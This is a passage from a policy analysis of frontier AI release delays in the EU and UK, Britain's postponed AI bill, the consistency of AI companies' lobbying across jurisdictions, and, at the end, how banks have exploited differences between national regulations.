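*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the best overall picture. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's rates were by far the highest, at about 26% and 15%.

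The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. They attributed nine cases to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They relied on public sources, and many public explanations of a delay come from the company itself, which may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that a product was not ready. The figure of 56 is therefore probably too high.

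The best-known cases, which include one from Apple, are not all of the same kind:

| Product | What happened | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Reached the EU about two months after most of the world, following questions from Ireland's data protection regulator | Compliance choice |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | The web app reached the EU 71 days late, but software developers had access from the first day | Compliance choice or commercial delay |
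| OpenAI's advanced voice mode, 2024 | Reached the EU about a month late | Compliance choice |
| Apple's AI features for the iPhone, 2024 | Apple held them back from the EU until April 2025 | Compliance choice, also useful in a dispute with the Commission |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024 | Meta's licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | Compliance choice that became a lobbying argument |

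Taylor Wessing (2024) links Apple's delay to the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for the largest platforms), OpenAI's to the AI Act, and Meta's to the GDPR. The AI Act is a doubtful explanation for OpenAI's delay, because none of its duties applied until February 2025 and OpenAI at first also held the voice mode back from Britain, which has no such law. The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

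Meta came closest to making a threat. In June 2024 it postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it to stop training on Europeans' public posts. In July it told Axios that it would keep its next models that could process images out of the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, Spotify's chief executive, then argued in the *Economist* that Europe was missing out on AI because of its fragmented rules. Meta may have first held back its products out of legal caution, but Zuckerberg was now using the delay to argue for changing the law.

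Meta also lost little revenue by withholding Llama, because it gives the models away. OpenAI and Anthropic lose subscriptions when they stay out of a market, which may partly explain why they did so less often. Meta resumed training on Europeans' posts in 2025 without any change in the law, after regulators had explained what it allowed.

The comparison between Britain and the EU also suggests that uncertainty delayed products more than the wording of the law did. The two have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies held back fewer models from Britain. The GovAI researchers attribute the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slowness in explaining how the law applies to language models.

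### Britain's postponed bill

In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would come within a year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they worried regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025 the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include the bill.

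Meanwhile the government signed agreements with companies it had promised to regulate. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The agreements, which are not legally binding, cover uses of AI in public services and research, and cooperation with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's also mentions possible investment in British data centres.

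The largest investments came with the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed in September 2025 during President Trump's state visit. The government announced £31 billion of investment by American technology companies, including £22 billion from Microsoft. In December the United States suspended the deal, and the *Financial Times* reported that the reasons included Britain's digital services tax and its food standards. Britain had by then delayed its AI bill for more than a year, but this did not prevent the suspension.

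Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. In a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked why the government had dropped its original commitment. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors, so most AI should be regulated where people use it. She did not mention losing access to models.

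By the autumn Andy Burnham was prime minister and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was giving a different reason. Narayan said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, that its copyright law already stood in the way, and that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). His argument addresses fears about models built in Britain, but the models British people use come mostly from the United States.

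In September, the UK government rejected a backbench bill to ban superintelligence but left room for narrower action on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The government was therefore willing to consider cutting off some models itself. Later in September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the "full range of potential interventions" was still under consideration.

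### The October clause on foreign AI companies

On 19 October 2026 the UK government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services and their suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set the detailed rules in secondary legislation after consulting the industry.

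*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026), an opinion article on the news site UnHerd, describes a much broader power, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Under the clause, the government could treat a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model, even if the developer had no office in Britain. This is similar to the EU's method of attaching duties to sales, but it covers only critical services and security risks.

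Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial changes, leaving members very little time to examine it. That criticism is fair, given how broad the power is. Smith also warns that the clause could cause Britain to lose access to models, and cites the GovAI figure of 7%. But the same study found that companies withheld no publicly released model from Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026, and that data protection law had caused most of the earlier delays.

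The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, developers will not know what the clause requires until ministers write the detailed rules, so companies that dislike the clause will have another chance to influence it during the consultation.

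### The business secretary's warning and Washington's directive

On 18 November Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report that found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The gaps included no legal right to test models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The MPs warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the AI Security Institute will get access to models before release, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

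On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the idea of a frontier AI law. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC the difficulty would come if a legal step meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that a legal duty to test models independently before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

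Reynolds is right that a British law could not slow development in California. But other governments, including California, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier AI laws alone, and the EU regulates American developers that operate in its market. Requiring independent testing of every model before release would go further than the three state laws but would be close to what the EU's Code expects. Britain also has more to regulate than Reynolds implied, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

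The US export-control directive of 12 June 2026 is the best evidence about how Britain could lose access to AI models. It blocked non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic pulled both. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time. The GovAI researchers concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Days after the directive, Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026) reported on a proposed amendment to the cyber bill that would require the government to publish a strategy on the risks of relying on overseas technology.

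The directive also supports part of Reynolds's worry. It showed that Washington can quickly cut off British users, and an administration that dislikes foreign AI rules might one day use that power in retaliation. So far Washington has not done this to the EU, whose rules are much stricter than anything Britain has proposed. It has instead relied on a letter and an offer on tariffs.

Ministers should count only the risk that a law adds. In the earlier example, a law is worth 10 units and losing access would do 200 units of harm. If there is a 10% chance that Washington will cut Britain off whatever Parliament does, and the law raises it to 12%, the law's expected harm is 2% of 200, or 4 units, so it is still worth passing. A minister who blamed the law for the whole 12% would count 24 units of harm and reject it.

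### What is known about the companies' lobbying

The developers' offers to Britain are on the public record, in documents such as the memoranda and investment announcements, and so are some of their contacts with politicians. In October 2026 representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered MPs' questions about how they work with the AI Security Institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The *Guardian* found in 2025, from published lists of ministers' meetings, that Kyle had dined with Altman twice that spring. It also reported that the two had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, an idea that was not carried out.

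These records do not show whether any developer privately threatened to withhold a model from Britain over the promised bill. The sentence Reynolds gave the BBC describes a possible consequence without mentioning a threat. Constantin adds that, according to the *Guardian*, officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models because of a new regulator, which is also a fear about how companies would react. British lobbying rules do not require companies to disclose what their own staff say to ministers, so a private threat could easily have left no public trace.

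The public record does support the idea that ministers anticipated losing models and investment. In February 2025 the reported reasons for delay were Washington's preferences and Britain's appeal to investors, and in December 2026 a cabinet minister cited access to models. But ministers may also simply believe that existing regulators are better placed, as Lloyd's explanation in June 2026 suggests.

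### The case that the fear is exaggerated

The strongest evidence is that Britain has never had to wait for the leading model, according to the GovAI study, which tracked the top-ranked model on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited only once, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Companies also delayed fewer releases over time, even though the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Meta refused to sign the Code but did not withhold a public release in early 2026. But the Commission could not fine anyone under those rules until August 2026, so the study does not show how companies behave once fines are possible.

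A British law could copy duties that AI developers already accept elsewhere. A developer that publishes a safety framework and reports incidents in California could send Britain the same documents at little extra cost. To avoid doing so, it would have to give up all its British revenue.

The fear is more reasonable for models that companies do not sell to everyone. Several of the strongest models of early 2026, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations. A company can exclude British organisations without losing much revenue, and the US government may influence who gets access.

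The AI Security Institute's early access is also voluntary, and it is unusually deep. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models without the usual refusals and let it see the reasoning of its safety monitor. A statute might secure less access, because a company could provide only what the law required.

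But the companies benefit from this testing. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which OpenAI then worked to fix. The institute's attacks on Anthropic's filters led Anthropic to redesign part of them. By June 2026 the institute had tested over 30 models, according to Lloyd. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. Developers were therefore still giving access to their models while a law remained possible.

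The government could also keep testing separate from enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow frontier safety bill but argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The think tank's largest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing power to AI developers. The think tank's support for a bill therefore suggests that some people close to the industry do not expect a modest law to drive the companies away.

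## Whether the companies' positions are inconsistent

Supporters of a modest British law assume that developers would accept the same duties in Britain that they already accept in California and the EU. Critics doubt that developers accept those duties sincerely, because the companies have opposed similar ones elsewhere. Inconsistency is hard to prove, however, because similar-looking laws often impose different requirements.

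### A strict test

A fair test of inconsistency is whether the same company asked two jurisdictions, at about the same date, for incompatible treatment of the same requirement, when nothing in the law or the facts of the two places explains the difference. Six months is a sensible limit for "about the same date", because AI policy and the models themselves can change a lot in a year. A company would be inconsistent, for example, if it told Brussels that outside evaluators make models safer and in the same month told Sacramento that they make models easier to steal, although both laws gave evaluators the same access.

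A good deal of the companies' conduct looks more inconsistent than it is. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked California to strengthen it in 2026, but that was a change of position over time in one state. A company can also want a rule while preferring that it be federal. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that "frontier AI safety is best addressed at the federal level". The Future of Life Institute treats this as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state laws, but it was a small one, because Dario Amodei had already proposed a national standard that could override state laws when he opposed the moratorium that June.

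TechNet, a trade association that represents Google, opposed SB 53 partly because the bill's reporting duties could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. An association may take a position that some members dislike, so it would be unfair to treat TechNet's view as Google's. But if the test leaves out associations, it misses cases where a company signs a safety code in its own name in one place while an association it pays fights similar duties in another. The test therefore probably understates inconsistency for Google and Meta, whose associations did much of the lobbying in New York.

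A company can also tailor its arguments to its audience without being inconsistent. It can talk about jobs to a governor and about national security to the White House, as long as it asks both for compatible things.

The test should use the companies' own words, because summaries can mislead. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI argued in 2024 that SB 1047's requirements, such as third-party evaluations, would hinder innovation. But OpenAI's letter opposing the bill (OpenAI, 2024) does not mention audits or outside evaluators. In it, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that frontier safety was a national security matter for Washington, and that states would dilute scarce expertise by competing for it. He left subjects such as bias in hiring and deepfakes to the states. He also raised the threat of exit indirectly, by repeating a congresswoman's warning that companies might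 "simply not release models in California". OpenAI may have criticised evaluations elsewhere, but its main written objection was to the venue.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom on OpenAI's behalf. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it either signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had recently announced that it would sign the Code, and it had agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluate its models.

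Lehane argued that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", so separate state rules would duplicate them. He added that national bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise.

A company taking the European route would still have had real duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and outside evaluation, and the Commission would be able to fine it from August 2026. California would have lost some public disclosure, because the Code has providers send their safety reports to the AI Office while SB 53 makes developers publish theirs. Its attorney general also could not have enforced the Code. But it is normal to ask one government to accept compliance with another's similar rules. Governments do this through mutual recognition agreements, in which one jurisdiction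 accepts another's approval or assessment as its own.

The federal route would have left developers with very few duties. CAISI's agreements were voluntary and covered tests of abilities relevant to national security. A developer could have signed one, written no safety framework, reported no incidents, and still have counted as compliant in California. OpenAI was accepting those duties in Europe at the time. Lehane's point about expertise is a good reason to leave the testing of dangerous abilities to federal experts, but it does not justify exempting companies from publishing a framework or reporting accidents.

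This part of the letter meets all four conditions and is the clearest inconsistency in the four companies' records. OpenAI could reply that it had accepted both arrangements, so its own conduct would hardly have changed. But Lehane's proposal covered every frontier developer, including Meta, which had refused to sign the Code three weeks earlier and could have satisfied California with a voluntary federal agreement.

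Legislators removed a mention of third-party auditing from SB 53 before Newsom signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Lehane did not object to audits in the letter, but either route he proposed would have let a company satisfy an audit requirement without an audit under California's law.

The letter also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's submission to the White House five months earlier, in which Lehane (2025) complained that some state bills were "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI" and could impose burdensome requirements. In August, OpenAI used the resemblance to European rules to argue that California's were unnecessary. The final Code came out between the two documents, and OpenAI may have decided that it could accept it. In both documents, however, OpenAI wanted relief from the states' frontier safety rules in return for cooperation elsewhere.

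Lehane warned in both documents that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit while their American competitors complied. The same objection applies to the Code he was recommending, because none of the large Chinese developers has signed it.

In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The argument was weak against SB 53, which largely spares companies below its $500 million revenue threshold. California did not adopt the exemption. When Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Fortune (2025).

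By June 2026 OpenAI had moved a long way from the letter. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a post by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the company's proposal for a federal framework as including independent auditing and "no blanket safe harbors", meaning no general protection from liability. Earlier that year OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from some liability for disasters. The two positions, taken only months apart on the same subject, come close to a second inconsistency. They can just about be reconciled, because a shield against some kinds of liability is not necessarily a blanket one.

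### Third-party assessment in three jurisdictions

Assessment rules differ across jurisdictions. Illinois requires an audit of compliance, the EU's Code calls for tests of the model itself, and assessment is voluntary in Britain and under California's SB 813.

The table shows what each company has asked for or accepted. Dashes mark gaps in the evidence.

| Company | US states | Washington | EU | UK |
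|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed SB 315; lists "independent, objective audits" as a core element of state laws (2026) | Wants "independent technical assessments to be required at the federal level" (2026) | Signed the Code, including its safety chapter (2025) | Voluntary testing |
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 as "trust-but-verify" (2025) | Asked the Senate for mandatory testing and audits (2023) | Signed the Code, including its safety chapter (2025) | Voluntary testing |
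| Google | — (TechNet opposed SB 53) | Voluntary testing | Signed the Code, including its safety chapter, with reservations (2025) | Voluntary testing |
| Meta | — | — | Refused to sign; called the draft Code "unworkable and infeasible" (2025) | — |

OpenAI's position is the most complicated. It supports audits required by states, but wants the federal government to require technical assessments. In September 2026 Lehane said federal policymakers could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security, and access to highly sensitive information. He also endorsed SB 813 as a stopgap until Congress acts. OpenAI has accepted outside evaluation in Europe, where the evaluators need no access to American secrets, and this weakens its security argument. Its position is still compatible with a preference for larger jurisdictions, since the EU sets one rule for 27 countries and OpenAI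 wants one rule for 50 states.

Germany's Bundestag lobby register shows some of the lobbying that the EU's register misses, because it lists the position papers that companies send to German ministries and members of parliament. In an August 2026 entry, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), OpenAI declared that it was lobbying for a German AI safety institute. In 2024 it had told California that rival state and federal bodies would dilute scarce expertise, an objection that could apply equally to a German institute alongside the EU's AI Office. But the statements were made two years apart, and national security remains the responsibility of each EU country. On this issue Germany therefore resembles the United States more than California, and OpenAI's request is consistent with its earlier position.

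One apparent reversal probably did not happen. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment among OpenAI's September 2026 requests. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) had reported in June that Sam Altman opposed making developers get government approval before releasing a model. In his post, however, Lehane described the evaluation as something OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model. He did ask for independent assessment, which a law could require without giving the government a veto over releases.

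Anthropic has been fairly consistent. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both stayed out of the industry's campaign against the Illinois bill. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and permissions close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, and to let them publish their findings. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objected that much of what Amodei described was already law in the EU, which his post did not mention. The omission is odd for a company that signed the Code, but not inconsistent. Amodei's offer also goes further than the EU's rules, which do not require developers to let evaluators work inside the company.

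Less is known about Google. It told German officials in the Bundestag lobby register's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024) that it wanted the Code to contain obligations that companies could put into practice and that matched the AI Act. It listed six papers, one of them 102 pages long, that it sent to three ministries and to members of the Bundestag between October 2024 and February 2025. The register's summaries don't show whether Google objected to outside evaluation.

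Two other papers in the German register address outside evaluation of models, but neither names the company that wrote it, so they can't be used to judge whether any of the four companies is consistent. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objects to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, along with engineering support and computing budgets. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* recommends that the Code encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and encourage it before release only if the model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacks enough expertise of its own, and qualified assessors are available.

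The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as The Decoder reported. The final Code kept outside evaluation as the normal rule. Its two exceptions resemble two of the anonymous company's three conditions, but it does not exempt developers for having enough in-house expertise. The resemblance does not show that the paper influenced the drafters, since other companies and experts could have made the same points.

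The second anonymous paper also contains the best legal explanation of why a company might resist outside evaluation in Brussels but accept audits in Illinois. The recitals (explanatory preamble) of the AI Act let providers choose between internal and external testing, and a company could reasonably object that a voluntary code should not remove a choice the law left open. That objection would not apply in Illinois, where the legislature itself wrote the audit requirement.

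### Copyright in training data

AI developers train models on huge quantities of text and images, much of it under copyright. In the United States, developers argue that training is covered by fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. EU law lets companies copy works to analyse them by computer unless the owner opts out. In a consultation that closed in February 2025, the British government said it preferred a similar exception with an opt-out.

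| Company | White House submission, March 2025 | UK consultation | Copyright chapter of the EU's Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preserve "American AI models’ ability to learn from copyrighted material" | — (told the White House that the British plan would create "the same regulatory barriers" as in the EU) | Signed |
| Anthropic | — | — | Signed |
| Google | Wanted federal leadership on copyright | — | Signed, but warned of "departures from EU copyright law" |
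| Meta | — | — | Refused to sign |

OpenAI told the White House that opt-outs in Europe and Britain made access to training data less predictable, particularly for small companies, and asked the government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their laws on American developers. A few months later it signed the Code's copyright chapter, which commits developers to respect opt-outs. It could have declined that chapter, as xAI did when it signed only the safety chapter.

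OpenAI's decision to sign the Code passes the test, because signing it is not the same as asking for it. EU law already contained the opt-out, and a company can obey a law while trying to change it. OpenAI's position was the same everywhere. It wanted to train on copyrighted work with as few restrictions as possible. But signing the Code does suggest that OpenAI exaggerated the danger of restrictions. Lehane had written that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Losing fair use at home would be worse than respecting European opt-outs, but OpenAI evidently found the European restrictions tolerable.

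Google and Meta based their arguments on EU law. According to Stieffatre, Google objected that parts of the Code departed from EU copyright law. In the Bundestag lobby register's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), Meta asked for a pause in the AI Act and a better fit with the EU's copyright directive. A company does not contradict itself by defending fair use in Washington and the directive in Brussels, because it is relying on the law of each place.

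The missing replies to the British consultation are the largest gap in the evidence. A company that supported opt-outs in London while attacking them in Washington would fail the test, and the evidence here does not rule that out for any of the four companies.

### Why the positions changed

Differences between legal texts explain most of what the companies asked for in different places at the same time, but not why OpenAI changed its position on state laws between 2025 and 2026.

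OpenAI says it changed position because models became more capable and it came to see the risks differently. The order of events partly supports this. OpenAI made its request to California in August 2026 and called for mandatory federal rules in September, both after the Hugging Face break-in. Lehane's September request for federal rules on reporting serious incidents was consistent with what OpenAI had just asked of California. But OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits in May, two months before the break-in, so the incident cannot explain that decision. By then a large state was close to requiring audits anyway.

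Reputation is another explanation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that the August request could show regulators and investors that the company took safety seriously after its models' attack. In September, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company concerned only about its image would prefer requests that attract a lot of attention. OpenAI's campaign for a German institute attracted much less, which is modest evidence that the company also had other motives.

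The companies may also support rules because rivals would find them harder to afford. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies. *The Next Web* similarly argued that well-resourced developers already do what OpenAI wants the law to require. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, so it would have a reason to want competitors to bear the same costs.

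Suppose a duty costs every company $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. The larger company does gain an advantage, but mostly over companies just above the threshold. Startups owe little under the state laws, and OpenAI asked for startups to be exempt in both its 2025 letter and its 2026 post. A company trying to keep startups out of the market would have asked for the laws to cover them. Kimura's concern becomes more serious if legislators later lower the threshold. Kimura also accepted that stronger protections might be necessary.

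*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports interviews from early 2024 with 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests at the public's expense. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, while public debate focused on companies using strict rules to exclude competitors. The interviews show only what the experts feared, and the researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. But OpenAI's 2025 federal proposal, which let developers choose whether to take part, fits the experts' concern much better than Kimura's.

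No single explanation fits all of the companies' lobbying. Legal differences account for their positions on copyright, and incidents account for the timing of OpenAI's requests in August and September 2026. OpenAI's endorsement of audits is harder to explain, because learning about the risks, accepting a rule that was coming anyway, and hoping for a single national standard would each have led to it.

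### How the six predictions fare

The evidence supports some of the predictions from research on venue shopping much better than others.

1. Companies move issues to friendlier venues. The record bears this out as a description of what companies try to do. OpenAI, Google and Meta backed a federal moratorium on state laws, and OpenAI did better with governors than with legislatures. Mistral turned to the French government over the AI Act. Success was mixed, since the Senate rejected the moratorium.

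2. A company's preferred venue flips when politics change. The record does not bear this out so far. OpenAI has preferred a federal rule since 2023, and even reverse federalism is meant to lead to one. What changed was the rule it wanted: compulsory licences in 2023, voluntary cooperation in 2025 and mandatory safety requirements in 2026. The move to voluntary cooperation followed the Republicans' victory, as a theory of political opportunism would suggest, but OpenAI asked for mandatory rules while Republicans still controlled Congress.

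3. Companies vary their arguments by audience while their interests stay fixed. OpenAI's documents from 2025 bear this out. It told the White House that European-style state laws could weaken America against China, and told Newsom that European rules made California's unnecessary, while seeking relief from state rules both times. By September 2026 its aims had changed as well as its arguments. There are too few comparable documents from the other three companies to judge them.

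4. Rich actors work many venues at once. This is well supported. OpenAI has lobbied in Sacramento, Albany, Springfield, Washington and Brussels, and its German register entry adds Berlin. Google sent papers on a single EU code to three German ministries. The comparison is incomplete, because poorer developers' lobbying has attracted much less attention.

5. Opponents shop too. The record bears this out. Encode worked on bills in three states, and campaigners who lost an audit requirement in California and New York gained one in Illinois. *Show Your Work* attributes New York's decision to drop its requirement to months of negotiation with heavy industry influence.

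6. Losers reopen settlements elsewhere. Meta is the best example. It refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and by the end of September it had declared in the Bundestag lobby register's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025) that it wanted the Code and the Commission's accompanying guidelines revised. The German government cannot rewrite the Code, but it can put pressure on the Commission. OpenAI behaved differently over the Illinois audits, which it endorsed before they became law and then included in its federal proposal. It still wants Congress to override state frontier laws once there is a federal framework, as OpenAI (2026) wrote in its policy agenda, so the states' power to add further requirements remains in dispute.

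## How banks have used differences between national rules

Banks have dealt with differing national rules for far longer than AI developers have, and economists have measured much of their response. Banks have moved business to countries with looser rules, switched to more lenient supervisors, reworded contracts to avoid a rule, and argued for delaying rules at home because other countries had delayed theirs. The first three are mainly regulatory arbitrage, and the last is lobbying.

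### Moving business abroad

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, measured how fast banks from 26 countries increased their lending and investment in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared this with surveys in which bank regulators described their own rules. Banks expanded faster in countries with looser rules, and banks from strictly regulated countries expanded abroad faster. Other things equal, foreign banks' lending and investment grew 2.25 to 2.61 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most. That is large relative to average growth of 2.9% a year, but it compares the two extremes, so a government that loosened its rules slightly would gain much less.

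Looser rules also attracted far more money to rich countries with strong protection for property and creditors than to others. Houston and colleagues see this as a reason to worry less about a race to the bottom, because a poor country with weak courts cannot attract banks just by deregulating. The finding is less reassuring about rich countries with large financial centres. Governments may also loosen rules because money is already arriving. Houston and colleagues allowed for each country's growth prospects and looked at changes in rules as well as their level, which only partly solves this problem.

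Strict rules at home can also change how a bank behaves abroad. In *When the cat's away the mice will play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell studied business lending in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where foreign banks, mostly from western Europe, dominated the market. One Czech town's main lender might belong to an Austrian group and the next town's to a Belgian one, so the researchers could compare similar firms in the same country whose local banks had different home regulators. They treated lending to firms without audited accounts as a sign of risk-taking, since banks know less about such firms.

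Banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly lent more readily to unaudited firms. The 2011 draft by Ongena and colleagues compares towns whose banks came from strict home countries (the 75th percentile) with towns whose banks came from lenient ones (the 25th). An unaudited firm was 6.9% less likely to be refused a loan in the towns with banks from strict countries. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. The study had data on which banks had branches in each town but not on which bank refused a firm, so it links banks to lending decisions only indirectly.

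American banks show a similar pattern. Frame, Mihov and Sanz (2020) found in *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations* that US banking groups were more likely to have subsidiaries in countries with weaker regulation and supervision. Groups with such subsidiaries were riskier and added more to the risk of the whole financial system.

Expanding into a loosely regulated country may also do no harm. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, compared 916 cross-border bank takeovers with 7,297 domestic ones announced between 1995 and 2012. In the cross-border deals, buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the banks they bought, as arbitrage would predict. But the combined market value of the two banks typically rose when they announced the deal, and it rose more when the buyer's home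 rules were stricter. Karolyi and Taboada considered this more consistent with a benign form of arbitrage than a destructive one, and Karolyi later wrote that not every form need cause concern. A well-supervised buyer may run the bank better. But share prices reflect only what investors expect to gain, so they would also rise if a takeover let a bank take more risk at the expense of the taxpayers who would have to rescue it.

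### Choosing a supervisor

An American commercial bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter, without relocating. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to the state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Until 2011 a lender could also become a thrift, a kind of savings bank, under the federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OCC and most state departments charge fees to the banks they supervise, so they lose income when a bank leaves.

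Examiners rate each bank's safety from 1, the best, to 5. A bad rating can bring higher fees, more frequent examinations and orders to raise capital. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende 2014) compares banks that switched between national and state charters with banks that stayed. Among national banks rated 3, about two thirds of those that switched got a better rating at their next examination, compared with one third of those that stayed. Among state banks rated 3, the shares were half and about a third, respectively.

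The healthiest banks may be the most able to switch. To allow for this, Rezende used differences in the fees that supervisors would charge a bank of a given size, which give it a reason to switch unrelated to its rating. Ratings still improved after a switch. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, which suggests that their new supervisors had been too generous. Colonial Bank, an extreme example, gave up its national charter in 2008, when the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and failed the next year.

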